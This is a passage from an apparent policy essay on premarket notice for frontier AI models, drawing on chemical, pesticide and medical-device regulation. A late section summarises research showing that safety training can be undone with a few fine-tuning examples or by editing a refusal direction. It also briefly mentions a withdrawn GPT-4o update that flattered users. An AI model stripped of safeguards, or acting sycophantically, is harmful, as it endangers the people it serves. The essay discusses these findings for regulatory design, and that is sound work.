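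Maldonado argues for a better trigger, not for ending the rules. The article asks Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Most of the costs the article lists come from requirements more demanding than notice, so someone who opposes premarket notice altogether has to show that even a short filing costs too much.

A more political objection is that the leading companies want regulation because it will protect them from competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". This is regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. It can happen when an established company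 can afford the lawyers and testers that a newcomer can't.

Chemical regulation offers some weak evidence of this. Ashford and Heaton (1983), in *Regulation and Technological Innovation in the Chemical Industry*, report a small manufacturer's view that premanufacture notices took away small companies' main advantages, speed and flexibility. They also describe a 1982 study for a trade association, which found that suppliers of chemical ingredients developed 26 percent fewer new substances in 1979–1981 than in the three years before, and that companies with sales under $100 million accounted for about 98 percent of the drop. Ashford and Heaton question the study's methods and assumptions, and the manufacturer was speaking from personal experience.

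A revenue or spending test would answer much of this objection by exempting newcomers, but the exemption would create the gap that worried Newsom. A legislature can reduce this conflict by requiring little of small companies. A duty to file a short notice would burden a startup much less than a government power to block its training run, so it would do much less to protect Anthropic from competition.

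### Liability and incident reports

The main alternatives to premarket notice apply after harm has happened. Liability rules make a developer pay for damage caused by its carelessness, without requiring officials to predict which models are dangerous. American common law already imposes a general duty of reasonable care. SB 1047 would have spelled that duty out for frontier developers and let the attorney general seek damages if a breach led to a catastrophe, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. SB 53, which became law instead, imposes no such liability.

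The threat of a lawsuit probably makes developers more careful. But it is least effective for the disasters that governments most want to hear about in advance, because no company could pay for the damage from an epidemic, and investigators might never establish which model helped cause it.

Most frontier AI laws already include incident reporting. CSIS found that California typically allows 15 days for a report, but only 24 hours if people face an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

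Incident reports create no work for a developer whose model never causes trouble, and a law could require them from small companies at little cost. But they can't prevent the first incident. South Korea wrote its chemicals law after a humidifier disinfectant had killed people. Incident reports are therefore worth adding to premarket notice but are a poor replacement for it, at least where the first incident could be very large.

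Some critics would regulate the use of AI but not its development. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this could create even more paperwork. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on access to jobs, loans and other services. A company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

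### New chemicals in America since 2016

Opponents can cite the chemical industry as evidence that premarket notice is expensive. Engler told senators in March 2026 that some clients abandoned a technology because its market vanished during the EPA's review. At least one company went into liquidation during a review that lasted several years. Another client submitted the same information twice and received different answers. Engler didn't name the companies, so outsiders can't judge how far the EPA was responsible, and he blamed some delays on poorly prepared submissions.

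The filing figures are easier to check. In the table below, a notice of commencement is the form a company sends when it begins making or importing a new chemical. The figures up to 2018 come from Belton's *Is TSCA Impeding Innovation in New Chemicals?* (2019), and those for 2025 come from Engler.

| Fiscal year | Premanufacture notices | Notices of commencement |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 704 | 403 |
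| 2014 | 704 | 395 |
| 2015 | 593 | 267 |
| 2016 | 363 | 366 |
| 2017 | 437 | 292 |
| 2018 | 408 | 184 (October to May only) |
| 2025 | 156 | 42 |

Commencements are the better measure of innovation, because only about half of premanufacture notices have historically led to production. Both columns fell in 2015, before Congress passed the amendments in June 2016, though Engler counts 364 commencements for 2015, so that year's fall may be smaller than the table shows. Belton suggests that companies may have been waiting to see how the new reviews would work, but that can't explain why the numbers were so much lower nine years after the law passed.

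Belton also suggests that companies stopped filing for chemicals that were unlikely to be profitable or that they expected the EPA to restrict. Reviews had become more expensive, and in October 2018 the EPA raised its fee for the largest companies from $2,500 to $16,000. Restrictions had also become normal. Before the amendments, the EPA dropped about 70 percent of notices from review without further action. Since 2022, by Engler's count, about nine in ten of its decisions have included restrictions.

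Quick reviews almost disappeared between 2014 and 2018. Belton compared chemicals that entered production in May and June of each of those years. The share that had started production within 100 days of the beginning of the review fell from 20 percent to 2 percent. The average time barely changed, so the delay mainly affected chemicals that would once have passed review easily.

The table probably overstates the early loss of new chemicals, because it leaves out chemicals sold under exemptions. From 2013 to 2018, premanufacture notices fell by 42 percent, but the number of exemptions the EPA granted fell by only 22 percent.

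Companies already had to file notices before the 2016 amendments, though, and were submitting about 700 a year. The later fall is therefore evidence about the burden of the approval rule that replaced the old rules. It is weak evidence against a rule that lets a company go ahead after a fixed wait.

Opponents made stronger claims when premanufacture notices were new. A 1981 study for chemical manufacturers estimated that TSCA had reduced the number of new chemicals by 71 to 88 percent. But as Ashford and Heaton point out, nobody had reliable figures for the years before the law. One earlier study implied that up to about 660 new chemicals a year would have been subject to the law, and another put the figure at 300. Companies may also have rushed products to market just before the law took effect, which would have made the later decline look larger.

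The number of new chemicals in the United States later rose to around 1,000 in 1988, according to Nordbeck and Faust's *European chemicals regulation and its effect on innovation* (2002). That is more than either estimate for the years before TSCA, even though companies were filing a notice for each one.

### Comparing Europe and America

If notification rules hold back innovation, places with stricter rules should produce fewer new chemicals. Before REACH, a company in the EU had to test a new substance before selling a tonne or more of it a year, and the basic tests cost €85,000 on average. Companies selling smaller amounts, down to 10 kilograms, had to file a shorter notice. The United States required no particular tests.

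Fleischer and colleagues compared the two systems in 2000. They counted an average of 425 new chemicals a year in the United States and 143 in the EU, after reducing the American figure by a quarter to allow for different rules on polymers. They recommended that the EU copy the American system.

Nordbeck and Faust found that the averages hid the trend. The European figure covered 1983 to 1997, and companies notified hardly more than a dozen new substances a year in the first few years but about 300 a year by the late 1990s. The American count had been falling since 1988 and was close to the European one by 1999, although Congress had not changed the law. The EPA had widened its exemptions for polymers and low-volume chemicals in 1995, which probably explains part of the fall. American companies also did better on research and patent productivity, but Fleischer and colleagues couldn't show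 statistically that regulation was the reason. American and European companies didn't differ significantly in the number of innovations they described in their annual reports.

Europe's longer list of existing chemicals may explain some of the remaining gap, because its companies could use more old substances without notifying anyone. Interviews and case studies in the German industry, which Nordbeck and Faust also describe, found that companies had shifted effort from inventing chemicals to finding new uses for old ones, and had sometimes moved research abroad. The researchers considered regulation only one of several causes. But a company that avoids new chemicals because old ones are exempt is responding to grandfathering as much as to the notice requirement.

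European industry complained, according to Cordes, that companies registered only about 200 new substances a year, compared with around 2,000 a year in the 1970s. But the EU had no notification system in the 1970s, so the two figures can't come from the same kind of count.

In more recent figures, the EU has overtaken the United States. Under REACH, the number of new substances that companies registered each year rose from 47 in 2008 to 278 in 2015, and a summary by EuChemS, an association of European chemical societies, says it has increased overall since REACH began. American commencements were down to 42 in 2025. The counts aren't fully comparable, because REACH leaves out polymers and anything below a tonne, while the American figure leaves out exempt chemicals. Still, REACH requires more test data than TSCA, so heavy data requirements don't by themselves drive companies away. A predictable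 result may matter more to them. Engler says that some companies now launch new chemicals in the EU instead of the United States, despite REACH. ECHA, however, says that no single causal link connects REACH to innovation.

These counts don't measure whether the new chemicals were worth having. Authorities classified about 70 percent of the new substances in the old European system as dangerous, most often as irritants or as harmful to the environment. If a rule keeps the worst of them off the market, the counts record that as a loss of innovation. Ashford and Heaton found a similar problem with drug approvals after a 1962 American law required proof that drugs work. Companies introduced fewer new drugs, but a larger share offered patients a real advantage over existing treatments. Writing for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, Denison goes further in *Raising the bar for chemical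 safety will spur, not stifle, innovation* and argues that safety requirements encourage innovation. The filing counts can't confirm that either, because they don't show which products companies gave up or how safe those products would have been.

The best argument against premarket notice for AI may be that a delay takes up more of a model's commercial life than a chemical's, which can't be tested with the chemical figures. A successful chemical can sell for decades, so a 90-day wait is a tiny part of the time it is on sale. If competitors overtake a frontier model within a year, the same wait takes up a quarter of its time in the lead. That is a reason to keep any compulsory wait short, or to have the developer file while it is still training and testing the model.

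## When a changed product counts as new: similarity exemptions

A compulsory wait burdens a developer far more if it applies to every update than if it applies once to each model, because developers revise their models constantly. Most of these revisions are minor. Chemical companies also reformulate their products constantly, and regulators often give lighter treatment to a product that is substantially similar to one already accepted.

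That relief can be an exemption from filing, a shorter review, or permission to use another product's test results in place of the company's own. Only the exemption from filing leaves the regulator unaware that the product exists.

### Pesticides: a quicker review and borrowed data

In the United States, a company generally can't sell a pesticide until the EPA has registered it. A company whose weedkiller uses an active ingredient already on the market can get a quicker decision by naming a registered product and showing that its own is "identical or substantially similar" in composition and labeling, or that any differences wouldn't significantly increase the risk to the environment.

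The label matters because it sets out which crops a farmer may spray, how much to use and what protection to wear. The same liquid sold for a very different purpose may not qualify. TSCA's test depends only on a substance's molecular identity, so the EPA has to write significant new use rules to cover changes in use.

The second company can also rely on safety studies that the first one submitted if it offers to pay for them. The first company has exclusive use of its data on a new active ingredient for ten years, and can claim compensation for a study until 15 years after submitting it. If the companies can't agree on a price, an arbitrator sets it. A company that buys a registered ingredient and mixes it into its own product generally doesn't have to supply or pay for data on that ingredient, because its supplier has already done so.

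These comparisons start from a product that the EPA assessed before registering it. The EPA must review each registered pesticide again every 15 years.

A draft bill from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026) would bring similar cost-sharing to some industrial chemicals. If a company's notice led to a full risk evaluation, the company could recover part of the fee and the testing costs from other companies that make the same substance. Either side could demand binding arbitration after 90 days.

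### Two percent of a polymer

TSCA requires no notice for many small changes to polymers. The Inventory identifies a polymer by its ingredients, and a company may omit from the name any ingredient that makes up two percent or less of the polymer's weight.

Suppose the Inventory lists a plastic made from ingredients A and B. A company adds 1.5 percent of ingredient C to make it tougher. The plastic keeps its listed name, so the company files nothing. If the company raises C to 3 percent, C has to appear in the name, which makes the plastic a new polymer. The company must then file a premanufacture notice unless the polymer qualifies for an exemption.

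Since 1995, companies have been able to count either the amount of C they put into the reactor or the amount chemically bound in the polymer. The second amount is lower when some of C doesn't react, so a company can sometimes put in more than two percent and stay within the rule.

The rule is easy to check, and a company can't get around it by adding C in stages. Two additions of 1.5 percent count as 3 percent, because the rule applies to the total in the finished polymer, not the change from last year's version. But the limit applies to each ingredient separately, so a company could add four new ingredients at 1.5 percent each, changing 6 percent of the polymer, and still not have to file. The two percent threshold also doesn't correspond to any particular level of danger.

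### Categories that get a standard review

For most other new chemicals, similarity affects the EPA's review but not the company's duty to file. The EPA has always relied on comparisons with related chemicals, because the 1976 law didn't require companies to produce new safety data before filing. According to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*, the agency built a database of these chemicals that let it judge a new one without data on that substance. It also sorts many new chemicals into categories whose members share a structure and known hazards.

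Mixed metal oxides, which battery makers use in cathodes, are a recent example. A manufacturer that adjusts the proportions of nickel, cobalt and manganese may have made a new chemical, and may want to change them again a few months later. The EPA has developed a standard way to assess these materials, so its reviewers don't have to start from scratch each time.

Freedhoff told senators at a March 2026 hearing that once the EPA understands the hazard of a type of chemical, it doesn't need to reassess that hazard for each new member, though it still has to consider how people will be exposed (transcript, *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026). Engler, the industry coalition's witness, praised the category approach at the same hearing and described the EPA's work on cathode materials as "very protective". Companies can sell the new materials, but under significant restrictions.

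The House draft would give categories more legal weight. The EPA would have to rank information about the chemical itself first, information about other chemicals in its category second, and computer models last. This ranking is reasonable if the category is narrow, but in a broad category, a test on a loosely similar chemical could outweigh a model that accounts for the new chemical's structure.

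### When only the raw material changes

The sharpest dispute over similarity concerns UVCBs, substances that have no single molecular formula. The Inventory therefore describes them by features such as their source, how companies make them and the temperatures at which they boil. One entry for naphtha, a light liquid that refineries distil from crude oil, covers hydrocarbons with mainly 4 to 11 carbon atoms that boil between about −20 and 220 °C.

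A company can also make a naphtha-like oil by pyrolysis, heating waste plastic with little or no oxygen. If the listed name specifies a petroleum source, the oil made from plastic is a different substance, even if the two oils have similar boiling ranges, and the company may have to file a notice.

The House draft would instead count a UVCB as existing if its maker showed the EPA that it fell within the "compositional variability" of a listed substance. The EPA would consider the information in the listed name and definition, including the production process, the main carbon-number range and the approximate boiling range, but would have to ignore the source of the raw materials. A UVCB that qualified would have the same legal status as the listed substance, including any restrictions on it.

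The company would still have to approach the EPA, so it wouldn't quite be granting itself an exemption. But the EPA would only have to judge whether the substance matches a description, not whether it is safe. The draft doesn't require new test data or set a deadline for the EPA to answer.

In the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026), Schmidt, a lawyer with long experience in the industry, calls this idea "particularly elegant" and describes it as treating a chemical the same when a company makes it from a different source or by a different process. TSCA already does this for ordinary molecules, and it is hard to see why a fuel made from plant oil should need a notice if it is the same as one made from petroleum. The present rule can also favour the petroleum product simply because it was on the market first. Senator Ricketts argued at the hearing that a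 faster route for known chemistry would let the EPA spend more time on substances that are actually new.

It is hard to know whether the two substances are the same. A molecule's structure doesn't depend on where its atoms came from, but the raw material can determine which contaminants are in a UVCB. Senator Merkley pointed out that plastics contain additives that change their stiffness, clarity and colour. Freedhoff added that some plastic feedstocks release dioxins, a group of highly toxic compounds. A UVCB made from plastic could have the same boiling range and carbon-number range as petroleum naphtha but contain different contaminants.

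Earthjustice, an environmental law group, says in its fact sheet *Senate Republicans’ Sledgehammer To Our Nation’s Chemical Safety Law* (2026) that the EPA has found cancer risks hundreds of thousands of times above its usual benchmark from plastic-derived chemicals and fuels. This is a strong reason not to assume that a plastic-derived oil is safe because it resembles naphtha, though it doesn't mean every such oil is dangerous.

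Freedhoff's point that most listed chemicals never had a safety review probably applies to naphtha. Even chemicals added after grandfathering often had little scrutiny. By Freedhoff's account, the EPA did formal risk assessments on only about a fifth of the new chemicals it received between 1976 and 2016. For some of the rest, the EPA took a quick look and felt confident, but for others the 90 days for review ran out. If the same share applied to the new chemicals that reached the Inventory, about 4,000 of the 82,000 chemicals listed in 2006 had been formally assessed, or roughly one in twenty.

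Equivalence would free companies from restrictions as well as delay. In the first half of 2026, the EPA found only 13 new substances or uses "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk, according to *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (Duvall, Carra and colleagues, 2026). Every other completed review of a notice found that the substance or use might present such a risk, a finding that requires an order with conditions. A company that could show its UVCB was equivalent to an unrestricted one would avoid those conditions.

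A narrower rule could address many of the supporters' arguments. The EPA could ignore the source of a UVCB if the company showed that levels of the contaminants known to occur with that source were no higher than in the listed substance. A plant-based fuel might pass this test easily, while an oil made from mixed plastic waste might not.

### The Senate's four tiers

The Senate draft also has equivalency provisions, which Freedhoff thinks would let some substances skip the EPA's review. But the draft mainly uses similarity to set how fast a review goes. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works describes four tiers that separate well-known chemistries from novel ones, based on what scientists already know about particular categories and properties. Bergeson & Campbell describes these tiers as faster and slower tracks that depend on a submission's novelty and complexity. A company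 could also pay an EPA-accredited assessor to check its submission first, in return for a quicker schedule.

The draft leaves the length of each review blank. It also wouldn't let the EPA request an extension because of its own delays, even if staff shortages caused them. Freedhoff found it unclear whether a company could start production if the time for its tier ran out before the EPA had finished. If it could, chemicals might go into production without a completed review whenever the agency was overloaded. Earthjustice also objects to how the draft sorts chemicals, saying that some with serious health risks or known gaps in their data would get a short timetable.

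Another provision would let the EPA compare a new chemical's risks with those of one already on the market when making its decision. Earthjustice warns that the agency could then discount the new chemical's risks even if it was only slightly safer. That might speed up the replacement of a bad product, but nothing would require the company to withdraw the old one.

Freedhoff nevertheless supports streamlined reviews of substantially similar chemicals. She agreed when Senator Whitehouse summed up the approach as "Similarity, if not equivalency". Bergeson & Campbell also saw standard reviews for similar groups of chemicals as one of the few points on which the parties agreed. As the midterm elections approached, Congress postponed amending TSCA and extended the EPA's power to charge fees only until 11 December 2026, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson,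 2026).

### Ninety-five ancestors of a hip

In the United States, a company can get many medical devices cleared by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. The earlier device may have been cleared in the same way, so each device may only have to resemble the one before it, in a chain going back to products sold before the law took effect in 1976.

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, traced the comparisons with earlier devices behind an artificial hip that its maker recalled in 2010. They found 95 earlier devices across more than five decades. Some were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. Each change may have looked small, but nobody had run a clinical trial of the recalled hip before it went on sale.

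Thousands of devices are cleared every year because they are similar to earlier ones, and one faulty hip implant doesn't show that most chains of such clearances end in an unsafe device. But *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) found that devices based on a predecessor with a serious recall were about six times as likely to have a serious recall themselves.

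The Food and Drug Administration handles changes to a single device more carefully. It tells manufacturers to compare a modified device with the version the agency last cleared, not just with the last version on sale, so small changes add up until they require a new filing. Since 2022, manufacturers have also been able to get a plan for future changes approved in advance and then make those changes without filing again, which suits software they expect to keep updating.

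### One third of the original compute

How the EU treats a modified AI model depends on who modifies it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, whatever the original developer does after the main pretraining run counts as further work on the same model. The developer has to keep its documentation up to date, but it doesn't have a new model to report. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute, though it only has to document the change.

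The example model with 400 billion parameters took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the threshold is a third of that, 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Another company would have to train the whole model on 5 trillion more tokens to reach it. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens of medical text would use 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, one five-thousandth of the threshold.

A company that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, and can't estimate it, uses the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the company then becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A modification of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore make it a provider, but might not if it knew the size of the original training run. This cautious default gives modifiers a reason to find out the real figure.

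Suppose the company knows the number and makes five updates of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one after another.

| Update | Share of the compute behind the previous version | Total added, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 percent | 14 percent |
| 2 | 12 percent | 28 percent |
| 3 | 11 percent | 42 percent |
| 4 | 10 percent | 56 percent |
| 5 | 9 percent | 69 percent |

No single update comes close to a third. If the regulator compares each version with the one before, the updates seem to get smaller because the total behind the model keeps growing. If it adds up all the updates since the original, the company crosses the line at the third update. The rule is useful against gradual change only if the regulator counts from the original.

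Adding up the compute used for updates is harder when five companies make one update each. The third company would need to know how much the first two had used, much as an importer of 900 kilograms would have to know about nine others for REACH to apply to their combined total. A developer that publishes a modified model could be required to publish the running total with it, though nobody could easily check a total that several anonymous developers had added to.

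### "Substantially modified" in California

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Unlike the EU rule, this requirement covers the original developer's own updates. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a report.

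This lets a company choose a test that suits its products, and outsiders can see what it chose. But it also leaves the decision to the company that would have to do the extra work. Two developers could make the same change and reach different conclusions while each followed its own framework. That may be tolerable for a report to the public, but it would be a weak trigger for premarket notice unless the regulator could reject a company's test.

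The EU's code of practice for the most capable models defines similarity more fully. A developer can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and may not need independent outside evaluators. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on relevant tests and have no known differences that could be expected to raise the risk. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, which avoids Freedhoff's objection to the TSCA drafts. However, the code also accepts some reference models that were on the market before it was published. This is a limited form of grandfathering, and it would be sensible to end it once developers have enough fully assessed models to use instead.

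Scores on general tests may also give a regulator as little information about a model as a boiling range gives about an oil. Two models can do equally well on mathematics and programming even though one has learned much more about pathogens from its training data, so the comparison has to include dangerous skills.

### Compute, capability and safeguards

A law could define a substantial change by the compute used, by how much the model's abilities improved, or by whether anyone had removed its safeguards. A compute test is again the easiest to administer, but there is only poor evidence that it identifies the important changes.

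*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools. It estimates that most of these methods raise performance on the relevant test as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, often for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. One percent of the example model's compute is 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thirtieth of what the EU rule requires. The gains are specific to particular tasks, so the improved model isn't equivalent overall to one trained with five times the compute, but a regulator may be worried about only one task.

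Removing safeguards takes even less compute. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. If ten such examples totaled 25,000 tokens over several passes, the same fine-tuning on the example model would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, 200 million times less than the line. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, stopped 13 open-weight models from refusing harmful requests by editing them directly, without further training, so no compute threshold could catch the change.

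A rule based on capability would require a new filing when an update raised a model's score on a dangerous skill by more than a set threshold. The score measures what the regulator cares about, but the developer has to test each update, and the threshold has to be larger than the random variation between test runs. Each update should be compared with the last version the developer fully reported. Otherwise a model could improve by slightly less than the threshold every month and never need a new filing.

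A safeguards test is simpler for a developer that controls access to its model. Turning off a filter or training the model to refuse less is usually a deliberate decision, so the developer knows when it has to file. The test should apply only if an earlier notice showed that the model has a dangerous ability or if nobody has checked for one, so that a developer doesn't have to notify a regulator when it makes a harmless chatbot less prudish.

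Neither test works well once the weights are public, because the person who strips out the safeguards is unlikely to file a notice. A rule that applies to the original developer would work better. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already released. A notice for an open-weight model could include a test like this and cover the modifications that other people are likely to make. It would need updating when somebody found a much better way to modify the model.

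Researchers could work out how much weight each test deserves by studying a few hundred updates, including developers' own updates and modified open-weight models. They would run the same evaluations before and after each update and record the compute used, the change in dangerous skills and the share of harmful requests that the model refused. They could then count how many worrying updates each rule would have missed and how many harmless ones it would have sent to the regulator. If nearly all the large gains in dangerous skills came from large amounts of compute, the one-third rule would be good enough and would take much less work than evaluating every update. If large gains often came from updates that used little compute, as the published results suggest, the rule should depend mainly on capability and safeguards, with total compute since the last full notice as a backstop.

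Until somebody does that work, a regulator could ask for a one-page notice of each released update and require a full filing only when the update improves a dangerous skill or removes a safeguard. Some harmful updates would still not require a full filing, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, because none of the three tests is designed to detect flattery.

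## What the notice tells the regulator: missing data

A regulator can learn from a one-page notice that a product has changed, but not whether the change matters. Much longer filings can have the same weakness. A chemical company can answer every question on the EPA's form without giving the agency any toxicity test results.

A premanufacture notice (PMN) covers the chemical's identity, the production process, the expected volume and uses, the byproducts, the method of disposal, and the likely exposure of workers and release to the environment. The company has to supply only what it knows or can reasonably find out. It must submit any test results on health or environmental effects that it has or controls, and describe other relevant studies it knows about. But it doesn't have to run any tests, so a company that has never tested its chemical can file a complete notice with no toxicity data.

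Most notices also lack some of the detail the EPA needs for a refined risk assessment, according to the preamble to its *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024). A manufacturer may not know, for example, how a customer's factory handles the chemical. The EPA then uses a cautious default value. If that produces a high risk estimate, the company may send better information late in the review, and the EPA has to redo part of its work.

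The 2024 rule specified what companies must report if they can, including details such as particle size and surface tension, but it still doesn't require them to test anything. The EPA expected the whole rule to save the agency about $1.1 million a year and to cost industry about $200,000 more.

### Judging a chemical by its relatives

In 2005, Stephenson reported for the GAO that most PMNs contained no test data, and that only about 15 percent included health or safety tests. The Environmental Defense Fund gives similar figures: 67 percent of notices had no test data, 85 percent had no health data, and more than 95 percent had no data on harm to wildlife. Companies have little reason to do more testing, because it can take over a year, some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and about half of the chemicals never go into production.

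The EPA therefore predicts much of what it needs to know. Its chemists search published studies and the agency's files for tested molecules with structures similar to the new one. They also use statistical models fitted to classes of related chemicals. By the early 1990s the agency had about 300 such models for toxicity to aquatic life, covering around 100 classes.

Most of those models start from a number called log P, which describes how a chemical divides itself between an oily solvent and water. A log P of 3 means that the chemical is a thousand times more concentrated in the solvent. Chemicals that prefer oil generally get into fish more easily, so a model for a simple class of solvents might look like this, with rounded numbers for illustration:

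log LC50 = 1.7 − 0.9 × log P

The formula gives the LC50, the concentration that kills half the fish, in millimoles per litre. For a log P of 3 it gives 0.1, which is 15 milligrams per litre if the molecule weighs 150 daltons. The EPA treats anything from 1 to 100 milligrams per litre as a moderate concern. An error in a basic physical property like log P carries through to the safety estimate. If the true log P is 4, the LC50 falls to about 2 milligrams per litre, so the chemical is about eight times as toxic as the agency thought.

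This kind of screening is quick. In 2005 only about 20 percent of notices went on to a detailed review. EPA officials told the GAO that their models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a dangerous chemical.

### Europe's tests as an answer key

Regulators had already had a good opportunity to check that belief. Before REACH, companies' files on new substances in Europe had to include a "base set" of test results. The European Commission lists toxicity and ecotoxicity studies among the required contents, alongside the chemical's identity, production process and uses. The EPA could make predictions for the same substances to compare with Europe's measurements.

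In the early 1990s, U.S. and European authorities compared EPA experts' predictions of each property with measurements, using up to 144 substances that companies had notified in Europe. Both sides agreed on what would count as a match. For most physical properties and for toxicity to aquatic life, a prediction had to be within a factor of ten of the measurement. *U.S. EPA/EC Joint Project on the Evaluation of (Quantitative) Structure Activity Relationships* (EPA, 1993) gives the results.

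| Property or effect | Agreement | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| How easily the chemical breaks down in the environment | 93 percent | Not given |
| Mutations | 87 or 94 percent | Disputed |
| Poisoning from one swallowed dose | 85 percent | Nearly all too low |
| Poisoning of fish | 82 percent | More often too high |
| Poisoning of water fleas | 71 percent | Both ways |
| Solubility in water | 68 percent | Both ways |
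| Vapour pressure | 63 percent | Both ways |
| Log P | About 60 percent | Not given |
| General toxicity after repeated doses | 57 percent | More often too low |

The two figures for mutations come from a disagreement over 12 chemicals. The EPA predicted that they could cause mutations, but the European tests detected none. EPA experts argued that the laboratories had used tests known to be insensitive to those kinds of chemical. Counting the 12 as correct predictions gives the 94 percent figure.

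High agreement can be misleading when most chemicals don't have the hazard being predicted. For skin allergies, the EPA's predictions matched the European results for 117 of 140 chemicals, or 84 percent. If the EPA had predicted that none of the 140 caused skin allergies, it would have been right about 112 of them, or 80 percent. A better measure is the share of allergy-causing chemicals the EPA caught, which can be calculated from the figures it gives.

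| Effect | Classified as dangerous in Europe | Missed or clearly underrated by the EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning from one swallowed dose | 21 | 18 |
| Skin allergy | 28 | 19 |
| Eye irritation or burns | 26 | 10 |
| Skin irritation or burns | 18 | 8 |
| General toxicity after repeated doses | 8 | 6 |

EPA reviewers normally focus on long-term harm rather than the first four effects, which they predicted mainly for the study. The last row should worry a regulator more, even though it covers only eight chemicals. Across all 143 chemicals in that comparison, the EPA underrated toxicity from repeated doses for 42 and overrated it for 19. Its officials later told the GAO the opposite, that the agency overrated toxicity more often than it underrated it. That was true for fish, where overestimates outnumbered underestimates by 14 to 9.

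Most of the mistakes were small. For 23 of the 42 chemicals, the EPA had predicted "low" concern and the test supported "low-moderate". The sample also contained more drugs and pesticides, and fewer polymers, than the agency usually reviews. The EPA reasonably concluded that its method was a useful screen, but that it should consider asking for a repeated-dose test whenever it expected moderate or high exposure.

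Models have improved since then, though the later evidence in these sources is thin. The Danish EPA (2001) put the accuracy of its own models at roughly 70 to 85 percent. Stephenson reported that PPG Industries, a paint and coatings company, found in a study the same year that the US EPA's models predicted the toxicity of polymers to trout very well but were wrong in about a quarter of cases for algae growth.

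### What the tests didn't look for

The comparison also revealed gaps in the European tests. For 66 of the 144 chemicals, EPA experts suspected a kind of harm that the base set didn't investigate. They predicted effects on development for 46 chemicals, cancer for 33, damage to the nervous system for 21 and harm to reproduction for 13. Nobody had confirmed these predictions, but a company could have passed every test in the base set without producing evidence for or against them. In its half of the conclusions, the European Commission called this "a considerable source of disquiet".

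The Commission nevertheless kept the fixed tests. Twelve national authorities ran the European system, and four more were about to join. The Commission argued that a group of experts in one agency could make good predictions, but that a system spread across many countries needed published criteria that every office would apply in the same way. If Europe did come to rely on predictions, one option was to let a prediction put a chemical in a danger category but not keep it out of one.

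REACH later widened the tests to cover algae and reproductive effects. *Synthesizing TSCA and REACH* (Applegate, 2009) describes REACH as a deliberate reversal of many of the choices Congress made in TSCA. REACH's slogan is "no data, no market", meaning that a company can't sell a substance before registering it with the required information.

In practice, a company can register a substance without all the test data that the slogan "no data, no market" implies. Before registration, ECHA checks only that the file is complete. A company may fill a required field with results from a similar substance, or with an argument that the test is unnecessary. For the most demanding animal studies, it submits a proposal to do the test and waits for permission. ECHA assesses the quality of the science in a separate compliance check, usually after the substance is on the market.

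Many files fail that check. In 2018 ECHA found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of the registrations it examined. It tends to choose files that look suspicious, so the share for all registrations was probably lower. A less selective German government screening, published in 2015, covered more than 1,800 files for the highest tonnage band and still found that more than half fell short of at least one requirement. A company with a deficient file can normally keep selling the chemical while it fills the gaps.

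REACH still gives European officials much more data than a typical PMN gave the EPA. A file with eight good studies and poor reasons for omitting two others is better than a file with no studies. But a legislature that copies REACH's "no data, no market" rule should budget for people to read the files, because a computer can only check that a company has filled in the fields.

### What the EPA can do when it doesn't know

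Until 2016, missing data mostly helped the company, because production could start once the review period ran out. Now three of the five findings that the EPA can make lead to an order: that it has insufficient information for a reasoned evaluation; that without such information the chemical may present an unreasonable risk; or that companies will make the chemical in substantial quantities and substantial amounts will reach the environment or people. The other two findings are that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, or that it is not likely to. An order can ban production until the company supplies certain test results, or allow production on conditions such as gloves, closed equipment or a limit on releases to water. It can also let the company sell a set volume before a test is due, so that sales help pay for the test.

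The EPA may drop a restriction from an order if new information shows that it is unnecessary. After public comments on the 2024 rule, the EPA added that it may also tighten an order, and that the new information can come from anyone. If a university laboratory finds a problem, for example, the EPA could impose stricter terms on a company even if the company never looked for the problem itself.

### "More likely than not"

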